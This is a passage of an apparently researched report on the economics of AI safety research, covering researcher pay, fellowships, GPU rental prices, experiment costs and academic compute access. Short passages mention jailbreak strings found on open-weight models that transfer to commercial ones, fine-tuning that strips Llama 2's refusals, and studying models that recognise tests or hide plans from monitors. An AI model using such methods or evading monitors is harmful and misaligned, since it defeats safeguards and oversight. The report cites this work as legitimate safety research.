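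Chandar and Frazier stayed, and people know this because they wrote an article. Most people who turn down a company's offer stay in the same job, so they don't appear in records of job moves. Those records can't show what proportion of people accept a company's offer, or how much money the others gave up. The best evidence would be a list of job offers, including declined ones, like the offers Stern compared for biologists. It would show how many researchers a nonprofit could keep at a given salary.

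### Whether very high pay harms science

Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should not try to match company pay, even where they could. They say that teams do the most important science, whereas the companies believe in the "10x engineer", a person supposedly worth ten colleagues. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, in which larger collaborations had more impact even after accounting for self-citation, and examples such as the detection of gravitational waves.

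They recommend that universities do nearly the opposite of what the companies do, by raising the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, limiting pay growth for well-known professors, and competing on intellectual freedom and public purpose. As evidence that this can work, they cite studies showing that company research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it.

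Even after a 20% discount, though, Anthropic's average of $1.28 million would be more than $1 million. The 20% figure comes from comparing one company job with another. A university offers more freedom than either, so it may get a larger discount, but it would need a much larger one to compete with current offers.

The evidence about teams doesn't settle the question of pay either. A large team can depend heavily on one person, and good scientists may attract more collaborators, so a team's size may be partly a result of its quality. A university that capped its professors' pay could lose some of its supervisors and leave its better-paid students without guidance. Raising junior pay makes most sense where juniors are leaving. Judging by the model by Jurowetzki and colleagues, researchers five years into their careers often seem to leave.

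High pay can also change who applies, which worries at least one of the companies. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they would not welcome this. The question is probably a weak filter, since anyone who has read about it can guess the answer the interviewer wants.

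A nonprofit that raises its pay has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it pays $200,000, most of its applicants could earn more elsewhere and have some other reason for applying. If it pays $500,000, it will also attract people who mainly want the money, and it has to spend time identifying them. But low pay favours people who have savings, or who don't have children or debts, and none of that has much to do with being good at research.

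### Fellowships as a source of new researchers

Fellowships are the usual way into AI safety research and have become a large source of researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. There are about 15 to 20 governance fellowships, and the review's rough guess is that they produce a few hundred graduates a year.

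Many of these programmes also take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that money for extra places is not their main limit. Organisers may not find enough applicants who meet their standard, and they may also be rejecting some who do. According to the review, even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and staff with thousands of applications have little time for each.

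Most fellows appear to stay in the field, at least those from MATS, the best-known programme. MATS reports that 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Chris Clay's count across several programmes was also around 80%, though Clay gave several reasons to distrust it. According to the review, the true rate across all fellowships is unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. MATS is prestigious and very selective, so some of its fellows would probably have found jobs in AI safety without it.

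If 80% of 2,000 fellows wanted to stay, there would be 1,600 new researchers in one year. Employing them all at the $400,000 per technical researcher-year used earlier would cost $640 million a year, a large part of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI work in 2026. They would also need 400 supervisors if each supervisor can direct four people. Some people may do more than one fellowship, and beginners should cost less than $400,000 a year, but donors would still struggle to employ a group this size for long. Many fellows will have to find jobs with companies, governments or universities.

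Working "on AI safety" includes working on a frontier company's safety team. A donor-funded fellowship can therefore select and train people whom Anthropic or Google DeepMind then hires, which is frustrating for a donor who wanted to build up independent research. Nonprofits still get some benefit, because a company that can hire from a fellowship has less need to hire from METR. This benefit is largest for junior jobs.

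### Whether a company hire is a loss to safety

When someone joins a company, the effect on safety research depends partly on where they came from. Tiku reported that in July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. No safety nonprofit lost an employee, and safety research gained a very able researcher. If a METR evaluator took the same job, OpenAI would gain roughly what METR lost, and METR would have to pay the current market rate for a replacement.

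For some kinds of safety research, moving from a nonprofit to a company may well make the researcher more productive too. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that many kinds of research benefit greatly from a company's models, compute and infrastructure. Its examples include testing whether safeguards hold up against specific threats, deliberately building models that misbehave so that researchers can test remedies, and finding ways to supervise systems more capable than people. Interpretability research has also begun to need more compute.

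Others think the work does harm anywhere in the company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* always advises software engineers against joining a frontier company, arguing that these companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable and that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. This is a reason to want the companies to do less, but it doesn't follow that one more safety researcher makes things worse. If that person declines the job, the company will probably train the same model and hire somebody who may care less about safety. The argument applies more strongly to engineers whose work directly improves the models, and to safety staff whose presence mainly reassures customers and regulators.

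Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because accepting them would have meant that his life's work could do harm. Company researchers have the same motive to dismiss warnings, and many also have a financial one. An employee who earns $808,000 a year in shares loses money if an alarming result delays a product. This conflict of interest strengthens the case for outside evaluators.

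Some researchers do leave the companies. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (Budongjing, 2026) is a Chinese summary of *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes people leaving over safety, over military contracts, or because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Some former employees have set up independent auditors such as AVERI. A few years at a frontier company can give researchers the experience that nonprofits lack and enough savings to accept a nonprofit salary. But a company may let people keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticise it, which would make them much less useful as independent critics.

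These eight people agreed to tell a magazine why they left, so they are hardly typical, and the interviews don't show how many others stayed or moved to a rival company. Jacob Coxon, one of the eight, worked on making models more capable at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. Surveys of job titles would have counted Coxon as a gain for Anthropic that summer and a loss that autumn. Following the same people for several years would show much more clearly how many return to independent work and how many of those become supervisors.

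For donors, what kind of research people do matters more than how many of them move. An interpretability researcher who joins Anthropic can study the company's newest model from the inside and may publish methods that others can use, but an evaluator who joins can no longer independently assess its models for the public, however good their access is.

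## Compute prices and the cost of a safety experiment

The price of renting the chips that safety researchers use fell until late 2025, then rose in 2026. How much this matters to a project depends on what it pays for. A nonprofit that rents a chip pays by the hour. A team repeating an old experiment needs a fixed amount of computation and can use whichever chip does it most cheaply. A frontier company pays for a training run large enough to produce a leading model.

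A chip that costs more per hour can cost less per job if it is fast enough. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power, puts the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 about 83% above that of the older A100. A job that runs three times faster on the H100 therefore costs about 61% as much as it would on the A100 (1.83 ÷ 3). If it runs only one and a half times faster, it costs about 22% more.

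For a training run, the amount of computation matters as well:

**cost of a training run = amount of computation × price per unit of computation**

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company's bill would grow that much in a year if it used four times as much computation while the price per unit fell by 40% (4 × 0.6 = 2.4). Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in chips and electricity, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The $40 million covers only the part of the chips' working life that the run used up, so buying the chips outright would have cost far more.

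### Chip rents from 2023 to 2026

When Amazon began renting out servers with eight H100s in 2023, it charged $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 per chip. It cut the price in 2025, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs found the same server listed at $6.88 per chip in October 2026. Neoclouds, firms that mainly rent out GPUs, charge much less than Amazon, and their prices fell too. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* reported in December 2025 that H100 rents had dropped by 64%.

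By then prices had already started to rise. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) shows that this price rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. List prices rose afterward. In the table, the one-year contract price comes from SemiAnalysis and the later list prices come from IntuitionLabs.

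| Price per H100-hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, on demand | $12.29 (2023) | $6.88 (October 2026) | −44% |
| One-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Lambda, eight-chip server | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +33% |
| Runpod, secure cloud | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks of time | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |

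Nebius, another neocloud, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% on 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

Part of the rise was probably a recovery from unsustainably low prices. Introl calculated that a provider charging $1.65 an hour would never earn back what it paid for an H100, and that it needed to charge $2.85 to do better than the stock market. The low of $1.70 is therefore a poor baseline for judging how expensive compute has become. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 average gives more weight to large rentals. A small nonprofit that takes the listed price probably pays closer to $3.53.

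Rental prices for the newest chips rose much faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz tracked Nvidia's B200 from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 by 28 November, though it may use a different index. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does the most common kind of AI arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At these prices it costs about 3.5 times as much, so the same computation would cost roughly 50% more on the B200. The H100 and B200 prices are six weeks apart, and some jobs need the B200's larger memory, but SemiAnalysis also finds that H100s can offer the best value for training.

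A fixed amount of computation normally gets cheaper because new chips do more per dollar. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts this trend using Epoch AI's data. In 2026, unusually, old chips became more expensive and renters could not avoid the increase by switching to new ones.

Prices fell only for the oldest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) groups posted prices by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but this exaggerates the rise. In October 2024 that group must have consisted mostly of AMD's MI300X, because Nvidia's B200 and B300 reached the market later.

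Compute prices may now be starting to fall. On 3 December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI startups were quietly looking for others to rent their servers. Subletting alone is weak evidence of a surplus, since SemiAnalysis had already seen renters subdivide their clusters at the height of the shortage. But *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prices for multi-year rentals are falling, which is better evidence that supply has begun to catch up with demand.

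### Renting without a long contract

The 2026 shortage began with memory chips as well as GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud firms delayed or dropped new data centres because the projects no longer made financial sense. AI agents were also using far more computing power, and AI companies renewed their contracts for old H100s instead of letting them return to the market.

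Cloud firms could then choose their customers. They asked for longer contracts and more money in advance, and some large providers stopped renting out single servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. On Amazon's spot market, which sells spare capacity that Amazon can take back, people were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200.

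List prices hide much of the shortage. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for months and change them only when nearly all their machines are rented or too many are idle, so availability can fall while the price stays the same. In March 2026, a researcher could find an H100 listed at a reasonable price but nobody with one to rent. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells data about them, so it benefits from interest in the market, but the later rise in list prices fits its account.

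The shortage was particularly awkward for nonprofits. At the March price, 64 H100s on a one-year contract cost about $1.3 million. A team that needs them for two weeks would pay about $76,000 at October's advertised rate, if it could get them. Few groups with one-year grants can sign the longer contract, and those that do pay for idle time:

**cost of a useful hour = contract price ÷ share of hours used**

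A chip rented at $2.35 an hour costs $4.70 per hour of use if it sits idle half the time. Safety teams often run experiments for a week and then spend a month on the results, so the contract with the lowest hourly rate can easily be a bad deal. Several small groups could share a contract, but someone has to sign it and take the loss if the others drop out.

### The price of using a frontier model

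API users don't need to find chips, and they usually pay more for each token the model writes than for each one it reads. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $5 per million tokens while using billions a week, much of it through coding agents. The comparison is rough because the average depends on the mix of reading and writing, but the price of a token from a leading model fell a lot while the models got much better.

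The bill for an experiment can rise anyway, because agents use so many tokens. An agent works in steps, such as running a command and looking at the result, and at each step the model normally reads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds k tokens and the task takes n steps, then

**tokens read = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier text at every step, a 200-step task involves reading about 20 million tokens and a 400-step task about 80 million, so doubling the length quadruples the cost. The real increase is smaller, because developers commonly discount text that the model has already read and an agent can summarise its earlier work. But evaluations still get more expensive as models become able to work for longer, whatever happens to the price of a token.

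### Three experiments and their bills

One experiment described earlier involves finding and suppressing the internal pattern that goes with an open-weight model recognising a test. Renting eight H100s for three months to do this would cost about $48,000 at October's price for completed rentals, or $62,000 at the advertised price.

The cost of an experiment depends heavily on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. Just holding the model takes at least 13 chips, so in practice the researcher rents two eight-chip servers, which costs twice as much as renting one.

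Fine-tuning a mid-sized model can be very cheap. Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars training Meta's Llama 2 to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. One success was enough to demonstrate that this was possible, but a team studying why a behaviour appears might try five sets of training data on four models and repeat each combination five times, because chance affects the result. That makes 100 runs, or $30,000 at $300 each.

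Suppose a team evaluates a frontier agent on 100 tasks of 200 steps each, with three attempts per task. At $5 per million tokens and with no discount for repeated text, the evaluation costs about $30,000. At 400 steps per task, it costs $120,000.

The next table compares these bills with two salaries. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, lists a research engineer paid $192,000. The other salary is $394,000, the midpoint of METR's salary range in March 2026.

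| Experiment | Compute bill | Weeks of pay at $192,000 | Weeks of pay at $394,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, eight H100s for three months | $48,000 | 13 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning, one run | $300 | less than a day | less than a day |
| Fine-tuning, 100 runs | $30,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Agent evaluation, 200 steps | $30,000 | 8 | 4 |
| Agent evaluation, 400 steps | $120,000 | 33 | 16 |

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism*, one participant doubted that spending $10,000 on compute would stop any worthwhile safety project from being worthwhile, because the people usually cost far more. That seems right at $10,000, but it is less clear for an interpretability researcher who keeps eight H100s busy all year, which costs about $192,000, as much as the engineer's salary. The earlier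 example of a researcher-year included $60,000 for compute, which would be much too low for this researcher.

For a researcher who uses eight H100s all year, the rise in GPU rental prices mattered about as much as the rise in pay. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the yearly cost of eight H100s on one-year contracts rose by $46,000, from $119,000 to $165,000. Over roughly the same months, the midpoint of METR's salary range for research roles rose by $40,000, or $52,000 with benefits. The higher rental prices would have barely affected a team that only needs a few fine-tuning runs.

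These experiments also take staff time, which the compute bill doesn't include. To find out how hard a day-long task is, an evaluator may pay skilled people to attempt it. At $100 an hour, eight hours on each of 100 tasks would cost $80,000, more than twice the bill for the shorter agent evaluation.

### What donors bought directly

Some funders have paid for compute separately instead of leaving each project to find its own. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). The money went to Hofvarpnir Studios, which was to build and maintain the machines, and researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI could also use them. A second grant,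 made directly to the university in May 2025, provided $2,587,634 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

The yearly amount rose by 79%, from about $481,000 to $863,000. Neither grant page lists how many chips the money would buy, but the number can be estimated from other prices. The University of Utah paid $2.15 million for ten servers with a total of 80 high-end GPUs, according to SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs*. At that price, about $26,900 per chip, the second Berkeley grant would buy 96 chips, with nothing left for electricity or technicians.

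If the lab had rented instead, on one-year contracts, $863,000 would have paid for 58 H100s at October 2025 prices but only 42 at March 2026 prices. Buying protects a lab from such price increases. Over three years of constant use, a chip bought at Utah's price costs about $1 an hour, plus electricity and staff. The risk is that the lab won't keep the chip in use, or that rental prices will fall as they did in 2025.

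The Center for AI Safety runs a larger cluster, with 256 A100s and its own support staff, that outside researchers can use for free. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which reproduces the nonprofit's tax filing, lists $2.8 million for the programme in 2023. The cluster served more than 200 researchers and 63 projects that year, so the average cost per project was about $44,000. If all the chips were available all year, an hour on one cost about $1.25, including the support staff. That was good value, though better chips than the A100 were already available.

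The cluster supported 36 papers in 2023, including some still under review. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that the cluster supported another 77 in 2024, and about 350 researchers in total by the end of that year. The cluster's 2023 cost comes to $78,000 per paper that year, but research takes time to publish. If the cluster cost the same in 2024, it cost $36,000 per paper that year. Neither figure includes the authors' salaries, which mostly came from their universities.

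In user surveys, 70% of researchers said that their projects would have been impossible at the same scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said that it had sped up their work considerably. People who get free compute have a reason to praise it, and smaller projects might have answered the same questions. Still, most of the 63 teams probably could not have found $44,000 elsewhere.

Running a cluster also takes skill. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* describes a cluster whose GPUs sat idle because the old system delivered data too slowly. Researchers had also filled the expensive storage with copies of the same training data. WEKA supplies the cluster's storage software and so has a product to sell, but the problem is common. A donor who pays for chips but not for people to look after them can expect to waste some of the money.

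A shared cluster can also become harder to join. By 2025 the Center for AI Safety was accepting new outside users on its cluster only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. New applicants without one had to rent chips or look for free credits from a company.

### Whether safety research needs frontier scale

No donor-funded cluster comes close to what a frontier company uses for training, so it matters whether safety research can do without that scale. Work on the Center for AI Safety's own list provides the best argument that it often can. Zou, Wang and colleagues wanted to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other commercial models, whose weights they could not see. They did the expensive part of the research, searching for strings of text that broke a model's safeguards, on small open-weight models that a university could afford. Some of those strings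 also worked on the large commercial models.

A test that is cheap to develop can also be useful for frontier models. The US and UK safety institutes used HarmBench, a set of automated attacks released by the Center for AI Safety, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Other safety questions are about open-weight models themselves, such as whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning meant to remove it.

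A small model can't show a behaviour it isn't capable of. If it can't tell a test from real use, researchers can't study what it does when it notices a test. They also can't study whether it hides a plan from a monitor over several hours of work if it can't work for that long. A safeguard that works on a weak model may also work only because the model is too weak to get around it.

A team could also spend a year fixing a fault in a small model that would have disappeared in a larger one anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *Safetywashing* paper found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability and the compute used to train them.

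Much AI safety research needs capable models but not huge training runs. Researchers can answer many questions about how a capable model behaves, and what happens inside it, by running a large open-weight model on rented chips. They can't learn how a behaviour arose this way if the cause lies in a stage of training that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing whether a different reward during that stage would have prevented the behaviour requires repeating the training, which only frontier companies can do at full scale.

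A team that isn't sure whether scale matters can run the same experiment on several sizes of model. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so with the same data the cost is proportional to the number of parameters. A team that fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters can add versions with 8 billion and 1 billion for about 13% more. If the effect gets steadily stronger with size, it will probably appear in a frontier model too. If it appears only in the largest model, the team has a reason to ask a company for help.

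Some critics think even frontier models are too small to reveal some safety problems. In the same Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a participant argued that experiments cannot deal with a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which the methods that controlled weaker systems stop working. If such a jump is coming, no experiment on an existing model could detect the problem. The argument gives donors a reason to fund theory, which needs little compute, but it is hard to tell in advance whether one will happen. Experiments can at least show which methods already fail on today's models.

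## Surveys of the compute that academics have

Many safety experiments need only a few chips, but university researchers still have to get access to them. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world about the compute they could use. The team recruited respondents over three weeks through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels that academics share across universities. About 60% of respondents were doctoral students.

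The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chips in the survey. 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so most depended on machines their university owned.

Universities can save money by buying servers instead of renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at less than $200,000, and the cost of reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes public clouds as too expensive for most leading academic research, but attractive for projects that need many chips for a short time.

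Two thirds of respondents rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the university's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out work on trillion-parameter models because they need two servers. Four A100s have enough memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, so a typical respondent could study the internals of mid-sized open-weight models but not the largest ones.

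### What a sample of 50 can support

If the 50 respondents had been a random sample, the true share of academics without a cloud budget would probably lie between 73 and 92%. But they were volunteers, and the bias could go either way. People who struggle to get GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about them, but people in AI Slack channels probably work at better-equipped universities than most academics do. One respondent, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming chips.

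Some answers may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a doctoral student may not know about a supervisor's cloud credits. The question was about cloud computing, so someone with $10,000 to spend on API access could truthfully have answered zero. Many evaluations of frontier models need only API access, so the 85% is a poor measure of how many academics could do that work.

The figure of four GPUs has better support, because two studies of published papers found about the same number. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in papers on large general-purpose models. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found that the chips language researchers reported in 2025 had a median combined speed of 1,248 trillion operations a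 second, equal to four A100 GPUs. Both studies include papers from companies, and both rely on voluntary reports of hardware.

A survey of satisfaction may still understate the shortage, because a researcher who gave up on large experiments years ago may report being fairly content. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) describes academics who have resigned themselves to a small budget and choose their topics to fit it.

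### Eight days or 108

The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to two ways of training Pythia-1B, a small open language model with a billion parameters. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 and could train it in 8 days. A desktop with two RTX 3090 gaming chips cost about $4,000 and needed 108 days.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated the model's full training time by timing a few steps on each machine and scaling up to the 143,000 steps of the original run. They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods on each set-up. One method discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. Another divides the model among the chips so that none has to hold a full copy. These methods normally slow the work down, but they free enough memory for each chip to process more text at once, which can make training faster overall.

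Together with faster software, the best combination cut the estimated time on four A100s from 41 days to 18, or 72 GPU-days. The model's developers used 192 GPU-days. The whole search took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A real run would take somewhat longer than estimated, because machines crash and the timing left out some of the work around each step.

The table adds two columns to their prices and times. It assumes, as they did, that a machine lasts five years and that it trains this one model continuously. It excludes the costs of electricity and staff.

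| Machine | Price | Days per run | Runs in five years | Hardware cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 108 | 17 | $240 |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 | 101 | $840 |
| Two H100s | $60,000 | 16 | 114 | $530 |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 | 228 | $570 |
| Eight H100s | $250,000 | 4 | 456 | $550 |

The gaming chips are the cheapest per run, although they take so much longer that they use more electricity. The median research project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so a single run on the gaming chips would leave two weeks for everything else. One run is rarely enough. A safety team that wants to know whether removing certain texts from the training data changes a model's behaviour must train at least one model with those texts and one without them. That takes 216 days on the gaming chips and 16 on four H100s, so the H100s are usually the better buy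 for a team with salaries to pay.

Only 17% of respondents trained language or vision models from scratch on large datasets, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field suffers when academics leave this work to companies. They cite CLIP, a model that links images to text. Researchers at first attributed its success to its training method, but more careful comparisons three years later showed that the method mattered less than they had thought. Academics are well placed to do such comparisons, but the extra training runs need funding.

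Even with optimized software, a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take about a month to train on eight H100s, which is better hardware than 90% of the respondents could get. Newer models are also trained on much more text than older ones of the same size. OLMo-1B, for instance, was trained on ten times as much as Pythia-1B.

### What has changed by 2026

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey for the number of GPUs academics can use. The best evidence of change comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that the median speed of reported hardware rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. Most of that increase came from newer chips and the spread of set-ups with three to eight GPUs. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that gave the number of GPUs used nine or more.

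The compute used to train notable AI models has grown much faster. According to Allen and Taufer, it has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years. The comparison is loose because one figure is the speed of a machine and the other is the total computation in a training run, but academics have clearly fallen further behind even as their equipment improved.

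Research money has also become more concentrated. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in 57 US computing departments rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Over the most recent year, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of US university research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

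National supercomputers are free for researchers, so they could in principle even out access to compute. But between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of their users were at R1 universities, the US universities with the most research activity, and these universities had roughly three quarters of the computing time. Some R1 universities have fairly poorly funded computing departments. The median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research in states that receive special federal help to compete for research money, compared with $14.9 million in other states.

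Those shares imply that the average R1 user got only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. The concentration therefore came mostly from who applied, so bigger allocations for existing users at small colleges would do little to reduce it. The figures cover all the sciences and end before most of the AI boom.

In a report from an NSF workshop in May 2024, Gil and Jha explain why many AI researchers don't apply to use national machines. Applicants normally have to describe their planned experiments and expected results, both of which are hard to predict in exploratory work. Queues are a problem for researchers with conference deadlines. Moving software from a lab's own machines takes weeks of learning, and some researchers don't know that the national machines exist. A lab that owns its machines avoids these problems, but its doctoral students have to replace faulty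 parts and update software, which takes time away from research.

Researchers whose university owns a cluster still have to queue for it if enough people share it. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users of university clusters. If each user wanted four GPUs, only about 89 of the 1,000 could work at once. Many of those users are scientists who don't need GPUs, so the wait depends on how many do AI research.

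### Whether more compute makes research better

Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 about large general-purpose models. They used a language model to extract hardware details from each paper, and surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited work, and the link was stronger for the total speed of the chips than for their number.

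They also report that papers that used more GPUs were more likely to be accepted, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers. Accepted ICLR papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two groups were very similar overall.

Chen and colleagues studied 13,921 papers from three conferences on language technology between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that named both the type and the number of GPUs, they estimated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's top speed, using the largest set-up in each paper. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of the reported computing power. Those papers received 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards.

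They then compared papers from the same conference and year on the same topic, adjusting for the size of the team and the number of organisations involved. In the main result, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile:

**change in citation percentile ≈ 3.5 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)**

A paper at the 50th percentile for citations would be expected to rise to between the 53rd and the 54th if it had used 40 GPUs instead of 4. With a different way of ranking citations, the rise was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation between papers.

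Another of their estimates is much larger, with the same tenfold increase going with 61% more citations. Both can be true because a few papers get most of the citations, so a small change in the chance of writing one of them changes the average a lot. Of the papers with the most powerful hardware, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. A funder who backs many projects in the hope of one very influential paper should care more about those numbers than about the change in rank.

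The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that papers or institutions with more compute do somewhat better, and Hao and colleagues also concluded that extra GPUs don't by themselves make research more influential. Chen and colleagues adjusted for more of the differences between papers, so their estimate of the size of the link is more reliable.

Neither study can show what would happen if a team got more GPUs. A well-known laboratory wins grants that pay for chips, and other researchers cite its papers regardless of how many chips it has. Chen and colleagues tested for this by controlling for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' visibility. In the papers with enough data, the estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7. Factors they couldn't measure, such as how good the idea was, may account for more of the estimate.

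Other biases could hide a real benefit. If large experiments impress reviewers, a paper that used four GPUs needs a better idea to get published, so the small projects in the data will be unusually good. Projects that nobody attempted for lack of chips don't appear at all. Poor reporting could also hide a benefit. Only 16.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined gave a number of GPUs. When they could compare a paper's number with the author's own answer, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper said, often for experiments they left out of it.

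A lottery would provide much better evidence. If a public computing programme chose randomly among applicants of similar quality, the winners and losers would differ only by chance, so comparing their later work would show what the compute had added.

Citations are also a rough measure of what a safety donor wants. A paper showing that a widely used safeguard fails may be worth more to that donor than a popular paper on making models faster. Researchers who run evaluations only through an API often report no GPUs, so Chen and colleagues had to leave these evaluations out of their estimates, even though they required a great deal of computing on a company's chips.

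### Public computing in the United States

The largest US remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free use of government computers and of services that companies contribute. NSF started a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners. By the summer of 2026, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

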